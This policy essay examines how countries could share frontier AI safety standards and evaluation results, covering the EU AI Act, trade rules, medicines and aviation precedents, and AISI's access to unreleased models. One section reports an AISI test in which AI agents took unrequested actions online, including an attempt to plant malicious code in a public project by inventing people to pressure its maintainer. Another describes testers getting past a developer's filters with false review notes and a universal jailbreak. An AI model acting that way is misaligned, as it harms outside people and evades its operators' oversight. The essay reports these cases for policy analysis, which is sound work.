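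Its definitions may be more useful for harmonisation than its practices. A "control incident" happens when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that get around its operator's limits or oversight, even if nobody outside the company is affected. Near-misses are a separate category. The Hugging Face break-in would count, and the Anthropic model's visa applications probably would too, though the state laws may miss both. Misbehaviour by an agent that a hacker has tricked would not count, because somebody instructed it. The agencies leave a scale of severity for future work, so for now a legislature could use the definition to specify what kind of event matters, but not how serious it must be before a company has to report it.

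Two weeks before AISI, OpenAI had published its own proposals in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a "safety case", an organised argument, backed by evidence, that the risks are acceptable. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and is working on a framework to codify its practices.

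AISI started a programme on safety cases in August 2024 and published a template for part of one that November. It may not have prompted OpenAI's shift to safety cases, since aviation and nuclear power used them long before either organisation existed. But AISI has two years of drafts ready if developers now want a common format.

### What a standard or a code achieves under EU law

An EU harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Article 40 of the AI Act gives a legal benefit to those who follow one. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request for the AI Act* explains that, for high-risk systems such as software that sorts job applicants, authorities must presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the Act's requirements. An authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong. The presumption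 applies only to the requirements the standard covers, so following a standard on record-keeping would not help a company facing a complaint about cybersecurity.

Companies can ignore the standard and work from the legal text, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out. Some documents from the same committee have no legal effect. StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* describes a planned guide that contains no requirements and gives no presumption of conformity.

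Article 40 also applies to general-purpose models, but European standards work has concentrated on high-risk systems. For frontier models, the Code of Practice takes the place of a harmonised standard. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes codes and harmonised standards as similar, since both are practical guides to compliance, but the Code has weaker legal effect. The Code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Commission could still find a company that follows it in breach. When the Commission sets a fine, it must take the company's commitments under the Code into account.

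The high-risk standards show how long the full route can take. The Commission first requested them from the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023. By October 2025 the work was so late that the two bodies adopted emergency measures. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) says that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts so that the key standards could be available by the end of 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* records one result, the quality management standard EN 18286. The bodies adopted it in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, almost three and a half years after the Commission's original request.

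Britain is still a member of CEN and CENELEC through BSI, which invited comments on the planned guide in its *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. However, under a 2022 EU regulation, only the national standards bodies of EU and EEA countries can make decisions on standards that the Commission has requested. British experts can help write a harmonised standard, but BSI's vote cannot secure or block its adoption. AISI's influence on European standards therefore depends on having good people take part in the drafting.

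ISO and IEC have published international standards on AI vocabulary, risk management and, in ISO/IEC 42001, how an organisation should manage its AI work. ISO/IEC 42001 helps an organisation pursue its own objectives responsibly, but the EU's AI Act is about harm to other people, so the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC could not simply adopt the standard and wrote EN 18286 instead.

None of these standards was written mainly for frontier models. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025), a memo comparing company plans with formal standards, finds that risk management standards offer well-tested terms and practices that the company plans lack. But the AI-specific standards were designed before general-purpose models became common, and they are updated less often than company plans. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that there is little stable scientific consensus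 for standards to codify, and that frontier safety practices often fit badly with established risk management or even undermine it.

Company plans, for instance, usually require certain safeguards once a model has a certain dangerous capability. Conventional risk management involves estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Nobody can yet credibly estimate the probability of a model helping someone to build a biological weapon, so the company approach is understandable, but it leaves a standards committee without the probability its usual methods start from.

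### How trade rules favour international standards

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules give governments another reason to start from an international standard. Under Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a country that writes binding rules for products must base them on a relevant international standard if one exists or is nearly finished. It may depart from the standard if following it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as safety. Under Article 2.5, if a rule made for such an aim follows the standard, the WTO presumes that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, and a country that objects has to prove otherwise.

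Peru won a case against the EU on this point in 2002. The EU let sellers use the name "sardines" for only one species, found mainly in European waters. But an international food standard also allowed the name for other species, including one that Peru exported, if the label added a qualifier.

The trade agreement pushes countries towards the same measurements but lets each choose its own level of protection. If ISO adopted a standard method for the biological test in the earlier example, country B could use it and keep its strict limit of one in 1,000. If B invented a different test, it would need a good reason not to use ISO's.

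AISI's own guidance would not trigger these rules. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, WTO judges held that a standard counts as international only if the body that adopted it is open to all WTO members. If countries can join the ten-member Network only by invitation, its documents do not qualify until a body like ISO adopts them.

It is also unclear how far the agreement covers frontier AI, since it applies to goods, and a model that customers reach over the internet looks more like a service. The WTO's services agreement says only that international standards should be taken into account. The EU did notify its draft AI Act under the goods agreement in 2021, so it evidently thought the agreement might cover part of the Act. Enforcement is also weak because the WTO's appeals body stopped hearing cases in December 2019. I expect trade rules to matter mainly inside ministries, where officials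 can use them to argue against a test that a colleague has devised in-house.

### What medicines regulators agreed

Medicines regulators have built something close to what frontier AI would need. In 1990, regulators and industry associations from Europe, Japan and the United States founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH). Companies had been repeating trials and animal studies because requirements differed between markets. For long-term toxicity studies in dogs and other non-rodents, for example, European regulators accepted six months, while the American regulator wanted twelve. In 1998 the ICH agreed on a guideline of nine months, although six remained acceptable under European law.

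Experts from regulators and companies draft each guideline together. The regulators then consult the public in their own countries, and only the regulators adopt the final text. A guideline has no legal force by itself. The European Medicines Agency adopts it as a scientific guideline, Japan's health ministry issues it as a notification, and the US Food and Drug Administration publishes it as guidance, which a company may depart from if it can satisfy the law another way. Few companies take that risk with a drug that took years to develop.

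In 2000 the members also agreed on a common format for applications. Four of its five parts are the same everywhere, and the first contains whatever each region requires. Regulators read the same evidence but can still reach different decisions, which is interoperability in the sense used for countries A, B and C. Frontier developers could use a similar file, with test results, model version and incident history in the common parts and local forms in the first part.

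The rest of the ICH precedent is harder to copy. Drug companies need a regulator's approval before they can sell a drug, so a single set of tests across countries gets their products to patients sooner. Frontier developers can already sell in most countries without approval, so they have less to gain from common standards. The regulators in ICH could promise to use its guidelines because they controlled approvals. AISI has no such power, and could take part in an equivalent body only as an adviser to a British regulator, which would first have to be created.

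ICH's first guidelines also rested on decades of toxicology, whereas methods for testing AI agents are still unsettled. Patients receive the same molecule that the company tested, but AI developers change their models several times a year. Unlike an unapproved drug, an AI model could also leave the laboratory by itself and cause harm elsewhere.

### Whether standards are too slow

AISI has found that the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete alone is doubling every few months. If it doubles every four months, it will grow 512-fold in the three years that ISO allows for developing a standard. A committee that started when models could complete one-hour tasks would publish its standard when they could complete 512-hour tasks, or about three months of full-time work. Any list of tasks in the original draft would by then be too outdated to be useful.

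Late standards can also delay laws. The law firm CMS reported that slow progress on the European standards had prompted suggestions to postpone parts of the AI Act, which the EU later did. CMS also reported that several members of the European committee had warned that the emergency measures to speed up the work could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

The usual reply is that a standard doesn't have to include the parts that change. Rules for choosing a sample, reporting a margin of error or logging a model's version will still make sense when the tasks are 512 times longer. The tasks themselves can stay in a separate collection that institutes update every few months. Some documents are also quicker to produce than a full standard. ISO can issue a "publicly available specification" if a simple majority of a committee's participating countries approves it, often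 within about a year. After six years at most, ISO must withdraw it or turn it into something more permanent. The EU Code took about nine months to draft.

This reply works for records, statistics and definitions of an incident, but not for capability limits or for anything researchers don't yet know how to measure. For example, AISI and Anthropic use different measures of whether a model suspects it is being tested, and a committee that picked one today would probably choose the wrong one.

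### Whether industry controls them

Experts on standards committees usually need an employer who will pay for years of meetings, which large companies can afford more easily than charities or universities. The European Ombudsman has dealt with a complaint about the EU's AI standards, in which an organisation questioned the Commission about transparency and the mix of experts on the committee. The imbalance in favour of large companies could be worse for frontier models, because a few developers employ most of the people who know how the systems work.

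The process has some checks. Countries, not companies, vote on the final text, and the Commission reviews a European standard before citing it. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) notes that anyone in a member country with a stake in the matter can comment on a draft, even without belonging to the national standards body. But comments arrive after the working group has made most of its choices, and a reviewer can only catch a weak test if somebody on the public side understands it.

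American organisations disagree about how large a role companies should have in setting safety standards. In October 2026 the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, says the commitment charts a path towards self-regulation and is in many ways a positive step. ARI, an advocacy group, insists in *The path for federal frontier AI governance* that developers must not set safety standards alone. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* proposes a regulator that would set them using industry practice, the government's own technical analysis and independent research, and could never lower them below a level already reached. RAND describes intermediate arrangements, including an industry consortium that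 certifies its own members.

OpenAI also wants international standards. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposes common measurements, common incident reports and a mechanism for making national and international standards complement each other, with the United States in the lead. These are sensible things to standardise, but doing so would also suit OpenAI, an American company whose existing practices would probably be the starting point.

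Shutting developers out would produce standards that nobody could apply. The ICH approach seems better, as companies help draft the standards but only public authorities decide on them. This depends on those authorities having staff who can tell when a company is calling a test impractical merely because it is expensive. AISI is one of the few public bodies that could supply such people, though much of their knowledge comes from access that the same companies chose to give.

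## Accepting another country's safety assessment

A technical standard makes test results comparable, but a country that adopts one can still insist on running every test itself. To avoid repeating tests, its officials have to rely on their foreign colleagues' work. European law would let the AI Office use a British test result as evidence, but the Commission would still make the decision about the model. AISI's published agreements with the American, Australian and Canadian institutes don't oblige anyone to accept another institute's findings.

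Governments will probably find it easier to accept each other's results than each other's approvals. In the biological example, country B could use country A's figure without having to allow a model that its own law forbids.

### What both sides have to settle first

Country B needs to know that country A's test measures what B's law covers. The Network's joint exercises and guidance have helped with automated capability tests but much less with safeguard tests, so a country whose law depends on safeguards has little to rely on yet.

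B also needs to know that A's testers are competent. For ordinary products, governments rely on a national accreditation body to check each laboratory's staff, equipment and procedures, and the accreditation bodies check one another under an international arrangement called ILAC. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades countries on AI governance, counts membership of such an arrangement towards a country's capacity for cross-border recognition. Membership is weak evidence of competence in testing frontier AI, since a body that is good at assessing laboratories that test toys may employ nobody who understands jailbreaks. A more direct check would be to give both institutes a model with a deliberately planted weakness and see whether each finds it, which is similar to what laboratories in other fields call proficiency testing.

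Even competent testers may be under pressure from developers. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI relies on developers' goodwill for access to their models. A foreign regulator would want to know whether AISI would report an embarrassing result about a company that could then refuse access to its next model.

Confidentiality is another obstacle, because a report on an unreleased model can contain the developer's trade secrets and instructions for defeating its safeguards. *Looking Ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief on AISI and the EU AI Office, lists mutual recognition of evaluation results among the closest forms of cooperation. But it recommends that the two bodies work separately on pre-release tests of sensitive national security threats, because every extra recipient makes a leak more likely. These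 tests are also among the most expensive to repeat. Sharing the score, the margin of error and a description of the method, but not the questions, would reduce the risk of a leak but make it harder for the receiving body to spot mistakes.

The two countries should decide in advance what happens after a bad result. If A finds something alarming two weeks before a launch, B needs to hear in time to act, and each country must be free to act without waiting for the other. This matters especially when A's institute, like Britain's, has no power to stop a release.

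Finally, B must be able to stop relying on A, either for one result or altogether. A should have to tell B when it changes its methods or finds an error in an old test.

### If the EU AI Office wanted to use an AISI result

By April 2026 AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos, while the European Commission would not say whether its AI Office had access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. AISI published its assessment, but the EU still wanted to examine the model itself. A Commission spokesperson said the AI Office would use its new powers to secure access from August if necessary, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. By September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing a later version, Mythos 5, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

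Suppose that next time the AI Office would rather use AISI's work. An American developer that has signed the EU Code gives AISI a new model six weeks before launch. With the safeguards off, the model gives usable help with the biological task 4 times in 1,000. AISI also finds a universal jailbreak.

The easiest way is for the developer to include AISI's findings, with AISI's agreement, in its report to the AI Office, because the Code already asks signatories to use independent external evaluators. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) says that these evaluators need relevant expertise and strict security, and that the developer must give them adequate access, for example to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), defines an independent evaluator as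 one with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. AISI seems to qualify, although the definition does not clearly cover an evaluator that needs the developer's goodwill.

The Code also requires evaluations to be reproducible. A developer can show this by giving the AI Office enough of the test data and code, but it can't hand over AISI's biological questions if AISI has kept them private. A successful reproduction by an independent third party would also count, but that means repeating at least part of the test.

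The AI Office would also have to check which version AISI tested. If the developer strengthened its safeguards before launch, the jailbreak may no longer work, and AISI's result would then be out of date. The figure of 4 in 1,000 would probably stay accurate for longer, because AISI measured it with the safeguards off, but more training could change it too.

To share an assessment directly with the Commission's AI Office, AISI would probably need the developer's permission, since it gets access by agreement and its agreements can restrict what it passes on. The AI Office, in turn, might be unable to discuss the developer's confidential documents with AISI, even though AISI tested the model. Article 78 of the AI Act, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78*, lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" of non-EU countries that have a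 confidentiality arrangement with it, but AISI is not a regulator. The developer could remove much of this difficulty by consenting to the exchange.

Another risk for AISI is that, if its result led to a fine, its private test questions could reach experts working for the company it had tested. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a developer facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the documents in the Commission's file without redactions. The regulation treats anyone who voluntarily gave the Commission information as having agreed to this. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional circumstances, and AISI would be wise to settle how its questions would be handled before sending anything.

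*Article 92* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and AISI could be one of them. AISI would then get much better access than it can by asking developers, because the Commission can demand the model's parameters and the same access that the developer's employees have. It can also make the company switch off logs that would reveal what the testers did.

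But when choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the candidate has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. AISI's agreements with developers would not automatically disqualify it, though a developer could cite them in an objection. AISI would also be helping to enforce European law against companies whose voluntary cooperation it needs in the UK, which seems a good reason to decline. The work would also be a new European evaluation, so it would not spare developers a repeat assessment.

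The AI Act lets the EU recognise foreign assessors, but only for high-risk systems. Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, assessment bodies in a country that has an agreement with the EU can do the work of the EU's own approved bodies. The accompanying recital, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 39*, supports mutual recognition of assessment results wherever the assessor is based. The Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no such clause. Even for high-risk systems, Britain would need an agreement with the EU, and their 2020 trade deal did not include general recognition of each other's product assessments.

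However the result arrived, the Commission would remain responsible for what it did next. It would have to justify any restriction or fine in the EU's courts, and AISI's finding that the model was dangerous would not be a sufficient defence by itself. In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings, but it needs preliminary evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and an alarming test result is not in itself a breach. The developer must still assess and reduce its model's risks, even if AISI found nothing wrong.

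### What AISI has agreed with the United States, Australia and Canada

Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a memorandum of understanding between AISI and the AI Office as a starting point. AISI already has such agreements with other countries, and their contents show roughly what one with the AI Office might achieve.

| | United States, April 2024 | Australia, May 2026 | Canada, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
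| **Testing** | A shared approach to evaluations; at least one joint test of a publicly accessible model | Joint research on measuring, testing and managing risks | Regular exchanges on methods; coordinated evaluations to be explored |
| **Information** | Sharing across all the institutes' activities, subject to laws and contracts | Capabilities, risks and good testing practice | Capabilities and risks, with Five Eyes channels for sensitive reports |
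| **Staff exchanges** | To be explored | Possible | To be explored |
| **Standards** | Work with other governments on international standards | Support for the Network's work | Interoperable standards, so that countries can recognise security practices |
| **Duty to accept findings** | None published | None published | None published |

The American agreement is the most specific about testing, but the UK government's summary of it, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), sets out only what the two institutes "intend to" do. The institutes went further than the summary required by also testing at least one unreleased model together. The agreement did not stop the White House from later asking American developers to withhold new models from AISI, though the White House has since reversed the request, according to The Straits Times.

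Australia's institute was still being set up when Australia and the UK signed their memorandum, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). For now, Australia would rely on the UK far more than the UK would rely on Australia. The UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* says the institutes will develop international best practice for evaluations together.

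Canada's agreement comes closest to recognition. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says the two countries will work on interoperable standards "to enable recognition and broad uptake of appropriate AI security practices". This covers practices, such as how a company protects a model from theft, but not test results. The two countries also promise to use Five Eyes channels, which is more immediately useful because this intelligence partnership of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States already has secure ways to share information too sensitive for ordinary email.

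Stronger wording would not have achieved much by itself, because the institutes on both sides test and advise, and a promise to accept each other's findings would not bind the ministers and regulators who make decisions. As a modest next step, the UK and Canadian institutes could each read the other's results before repeating a test, and explain in writing any decision to repeat it. That would save some work and create a record of how often the two disagree.

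### California's clause on federal rules

California's SB 53 has a domestic form of recognition, which lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead of the state's, but only for incident reporting. The text reproduced by Counsel Stack also requires that the federal document be intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk, and that the developer declare to California's Office of Emergency Services that it will follow the federal rule instead.

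California still enforces the arrangement. Suppose it designates a federal rule with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and a developer opts in. If the developer reports an ordinary critical incident on the fifth day, it has broken Californian law, even though the state's own deadline is 15 days. The developer can return to the state's rules by telling the Office. The Office must cancel the designation if the federal rule no longer meets the conditions.

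Enforcement and withdrawal are therefore clear, but the federal rule does not have to require reports to the state. California officials could stop hearing directly about incidents that they now learn of within 15 days. A government copying the clause should probably insist on a copy of each report.

A legislature could adapt California's clause to recognise foreign reporting rules. This would not need a treaty, because the clause lets California designate a federal rule, or cancel the designation, without the federal government's agreement. The clause does not let a federal test of a model replace any part of a developer's safety plan.

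### Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation authorities have relied on each other for much longer. The 1944 Chicago Convention requires countries to recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the standards behind them meet an international minimum. The authority in the manufacturer's home country does most of the examination of a new design. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies a new Boeing, and the EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) then validates the certificate. EASA accepts many of the FAA's findings and examines selected matters itself, such as unusual features or areas where European rules differ. The roles are reversed for an Airbus.

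An agreement between the EU and the United States, in force since 2011, covers most of the terms that AI institutes would have to agree on. The authorities check each other's competence, and a joint board oversees the agreement. Either side can suspend its acceptance of the other's findings, and each can still set its own level of safety and act immediately against a danger.

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017, and EASA validated it the same month. The aircraft's new MCAS software could push its nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. A review by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.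 These failings also affected countries that had relied on the FAA's certification.

After the second crash, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA did. China acted the next day, Britain and the EU a day later, and the FAA the day after that. When the FAA cleared the redesigned plane to fly in November 2020, EASA completed its own review, including test flights, before approving it in January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume commercial flights with it until January 2023. EASA also said it would examine American designs more closely in future. But the agreement stayed in force, and Europe did not go back to certifying every American aircraft from scratch.

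In aviation, the right to act alone worked, but only after people had died. It would work less well for an open-weight model, because a government cannot recall copied files the way it can ground a plane.

Aviation regulators also have advantages that AISI lacks. They control approval, as medicines regulators do. Investigators can examine the wreckage after a crash, whereas a government may never learn that an attacker used a particular model. The FAA is Boeing's home authority, while AISI mostly tests models from American developers. But the FAA missed the danger partly because it depended on Boeing to explain what had changed, and AISI depends on developers in much the same way.

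### How many countries should repeat a test

If three institutes test a model, each has a 20% chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their errors are unrelated, the chance that all three miss it is 0.2³, or 0.8%. If only one tests the model and the other two accept its result, the chance is still 20%. This seems to be a strong case for every country doing its own tests.

But their errors are likely to be related, since the institutes use similar tools and get their access from the same developer. Say that 10% of dangerous faults are beyond any current method, and that each institute independently misses one in nine of the rest. The chance that k institutes all miss a fault is then:

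0.1 + 0.9 × (1/9)^k

This gives 20% for one institute, as before, about 11% for two and about 10% for three. A second test nearly halves the risk, but a third reduces it very little. On these invented numbers, three countries would do better to pay for two tests between them and spend the money for a third on new methods, which could reduce the 10% that every institute misses.

Developers would welcome fewer tests, and *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that they would prefer some harmonisation between the institutes. It suggests that institutes could specialise. For example, one could work on biological risks and another on understanding models' internal workings. Specialisation would save the most effort, but if nobody else can test for biological risks, the chance of a miss goes back to 20%. A second institute should therefore keep enough expertise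 to repeat part of the specialist's work.

How far a government can trust another country's result also depends on whether the result is good or bad. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that evaluations can show that a model has a capability but cannot prove that it lacks one. If AISI shares a jailbreak, the AI Office can test within hours whether it works on the model, but if AISI finds nothing, the only way to check is to search again. Governments can therefore accept bad results fairly safely, but developers mainly want them to accept good ones, which let a product launch sooner.

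As a compromise, B could admit a model provisionally on A's good result and finish its own, smaller check within, say, 60 days of launch. This suits a model that the developer runs on its own computers, because B can still order it withdrawn. For an open-weight model, B's institute would have to finish its check before release.

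## Access to unreleased models and dependence on the United States

Other governments can use AISI's results only while developers keep giving AISI their models. AISI's continued access became doubtful in September 2026 because the White House wanted American officials to examine new American models first. The UK announced in October that AISI would keep its early access, and AISI then tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. The minister who made the announcement would not promise that the arrangement would last.

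### What early access gives AISI

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued in 2023 that governments could make effective AI policy only if they understood the technology better. Anyone can study a model once it is released, but with early access AISI can find faults while the developer still has time to fix them, and can often test the model without its safeguards.

Suppose that, in the biological test described earlier, a model gives usable help 4 times in 1,000 with its safeguards off and never with them on. A university team testing the public version would see no successes and couldn't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards are blocking it. If somebody found a jailbreak a month after launch, only people who had seen the result with safeguards off would have known that the model could then give usable help.

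AISI also has an advantage over private testers with the same access. As AISI argued in 2024, a state body can bring national security expertise and information to its evaluations. For example, an official with a security clearance may know which step in making a weapon amateurs usually fail at, and can check whether the model helps with that step.

Much of AISI's authority comes from its access to unreleased models. Ministers and foreign institutes listen to it partly because it has seen models that they have not. This access probably also helps it recruit. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has attracted top technical staff despite paying less than the private sector.

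### How the voluntary agreements work

The access agreements are not public, but AISI and the developers have described parts of them. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that, as a "trusted testing partner", AISI can disable the filters that normally block dangerous cyber requests. In September 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each said it had given AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of models with protections removed, and internal documents. Google DeepMind has a research memorandum with AISI that covers sharing data and ideas as well as models.

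No rule sets how early a developer must give AISI access to a model. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*, AISI promised to test models before and after deployment, and in its first year it concentrated on those likely to match or beat the best available. The developer decides when a model is ready for outside testing and when to release it, so it determines how long AISI has before release.

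AISI has often published results without naming the models. *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*, an undated Raconteur profile, reports that AISI had evaluated 22 anonymised models and published only two detailed evaluations. Every model was vulnerable to jailbreaks. Secrecy makes companies more willing to take part and keeps working jailbreaks away from attackers, but it also prevents customers and foreign regulators from knowing whose safeguards were worst. AISI has since named models more often, including in its assessment of Mythos.

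The developer decides how to respond to the findings. It can fix the faults, mention the tests in its own safety documents, or release the model anyway, as Anthropic reportedly did with Fable 5 and Mythos in the case raised in the House of Lords.

### What developers have changed

Anthropic's 2025 account gives the clearest examples. Testers from AISI and its American counterpart got harmful requests past Anthropic's filters by adding false notes, such as a claim that a person had already reviewed the request, and Anthropic then fixed this flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that disguised harmful exchanges from the filters. Anthropic said this led it to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the one method. It credited the two institutes jointly, so AISI's share of the work is unclear.

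OpenAI's account describes AISI's work specifically. In May 2025, AISI began trying to break the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and it later sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. OpenAI said it strengthened the safeguards in response.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had an interest in appearing responsive. But the accounts describe particular faults, and AISI could have contradicted them. They are better evidence of influence than the government figure that Cavanaugh and Camilleri cite, "dozens of vulnerabilities" found in tests before deployment, because developers may have left some of those vulnerabilities unfixed.

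In all these cases the developer changed the safeguards around a model and then released it. I know of no public case in which a company cancelled or postponed a launch because of an AISI result. The companies also employ their own testers, who might have found some of the same faults later.

### When agents attacked people during a test

The permissions that make AISI's tests informative can make them dangerous. In July 2026 AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks by having agents try to break into them. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. The agents had open internet access, as a human attacker would, and AISI had switched off the developers' cyber filters.

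In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions on the live internet that nobody had asked for. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer maintainer who had to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs in AISI's tests (21%) and took 17 of the 19 actions. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run out of 35 (3%). These rates are a poor guide to how the models behave elsewhere. Some agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind, so the runs were not independent. In some runs, faulty instructions also made the agent believe that it could not solve the task within its limits. AISI says the faulty instructions only partly explain the misbehaviour,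 because agents sometimes misbehaved with correct instructions too.

AISI made several mistakes of its own. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough. Nobody was watching the evaluation as it ran, so the activity that started on 25 July went unnoticed until the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic. AISI then stopped every run within an hour.

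AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the discovery, and paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. With support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), AISI had tightened its controls on internet access, begun monitoring tests as they run, and changed how it designs tests and the systems they run on. Some of the security work was unfinished. AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), published on 23 October, examined why the model had behaved as it did. Anthropic carried out a separate analysis.

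Some security specialists wanted stricter measures. In *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026), Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture says that such tests should run on equipment physically disconnected from the internet. That would have prevented this incident, but it would also make the test less realistic, because real attackers can look things up and download tools. AISI might therefore underestimate a model. Filtered internet access with live monitoring seems a reasonable compromise, provided the monitoring can block an action before it does damage. The NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, similarly warned in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) that detection after the fact "will not be enough".

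Public disclosure probably did AISI more good than harm. Public Digital's *What the AISI incident teaches us about modern cyber resilience* (2026) called the depth and clarity of the technical report "phenomenal". According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, a few commentators wondered whether the recent incidents were a stunt to show off the developers' products. This is hard to believe of AISI, because it described its own errors over 35 pages and then went without some of its most important tests for almost two months.

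The report is also some evidence that AISI will publish embarrassing findings about a company that could refuse it access to the next model, since it named Anthropic's model as mainly responsible. However, OpenAI and Anthropic had already disclosed similar incidents, so Anthropic had less reason to object. A harder test would be publishing a bad result about one company's model just before launch, when its competitors had nothing similar to admit. AISI's willingness to publish also doesn't show that it is competent. AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident independently, and a foreign partner should give that review, if published, more weight than AISI's own assurances.

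### How American officials came to go first

By then, the US government had been taking more control over who could use new models. In June it ordered Anthropic to shut off access to some models on national security grounds. Wallis (2026) criticised the order in *US order to Anthropic to shut down key AI models*. Bloomberg later reported, probably referring to the same order, that the government had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national.

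In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people, that the administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models. Until then, Anthropic and OpenAI had chosen the members of their own early-access programmes. OpenAI had also restricted GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. A White House official denied that the administration approved releases. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the White House described participation as "voluntary" and that CNBC's sources disagreed.

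AISI felt the effects by September, when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving the institute access to it. Kelly (2026) reports in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time AISI had missed the pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic announced that only some American organisations could use Mythos 5.1 and that it was working with the US government to admit others, including international partners. There was therefore no public version that AISI could test after the launch.

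On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). An unnamed British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

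Two days before Politico's story, OpenAI and Anthropic had launched three other models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) counts Anthropic's reported refusal as its second in a month, but neither company had confirmed that when the article appeared.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| June | The US orders Anthropic to cut access to models | Public; Anthropic complied |
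| 17 July | CNBC reports that the White House is choosing who gets new models | Two unnamed sources; the White House denies approving releases |
| By 9 September | Anthropic releases Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test | AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| 24 September | Politico reports the request to hold models back from AISI | Unnamed American sources, then an unnamed British official |
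| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the US has dropped the request | No public American confirmation at the time |
| 12 October | The UK says AISI's access will continue | AI minister Kanishka Narayan, on the record |
| By November | AISI tests Mythos 5.2 before its release | AISI's published results |

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the senior official gave two reasons for the request. The first was that "they're American companies", and the second was that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were safe before the companies shared them with partners.

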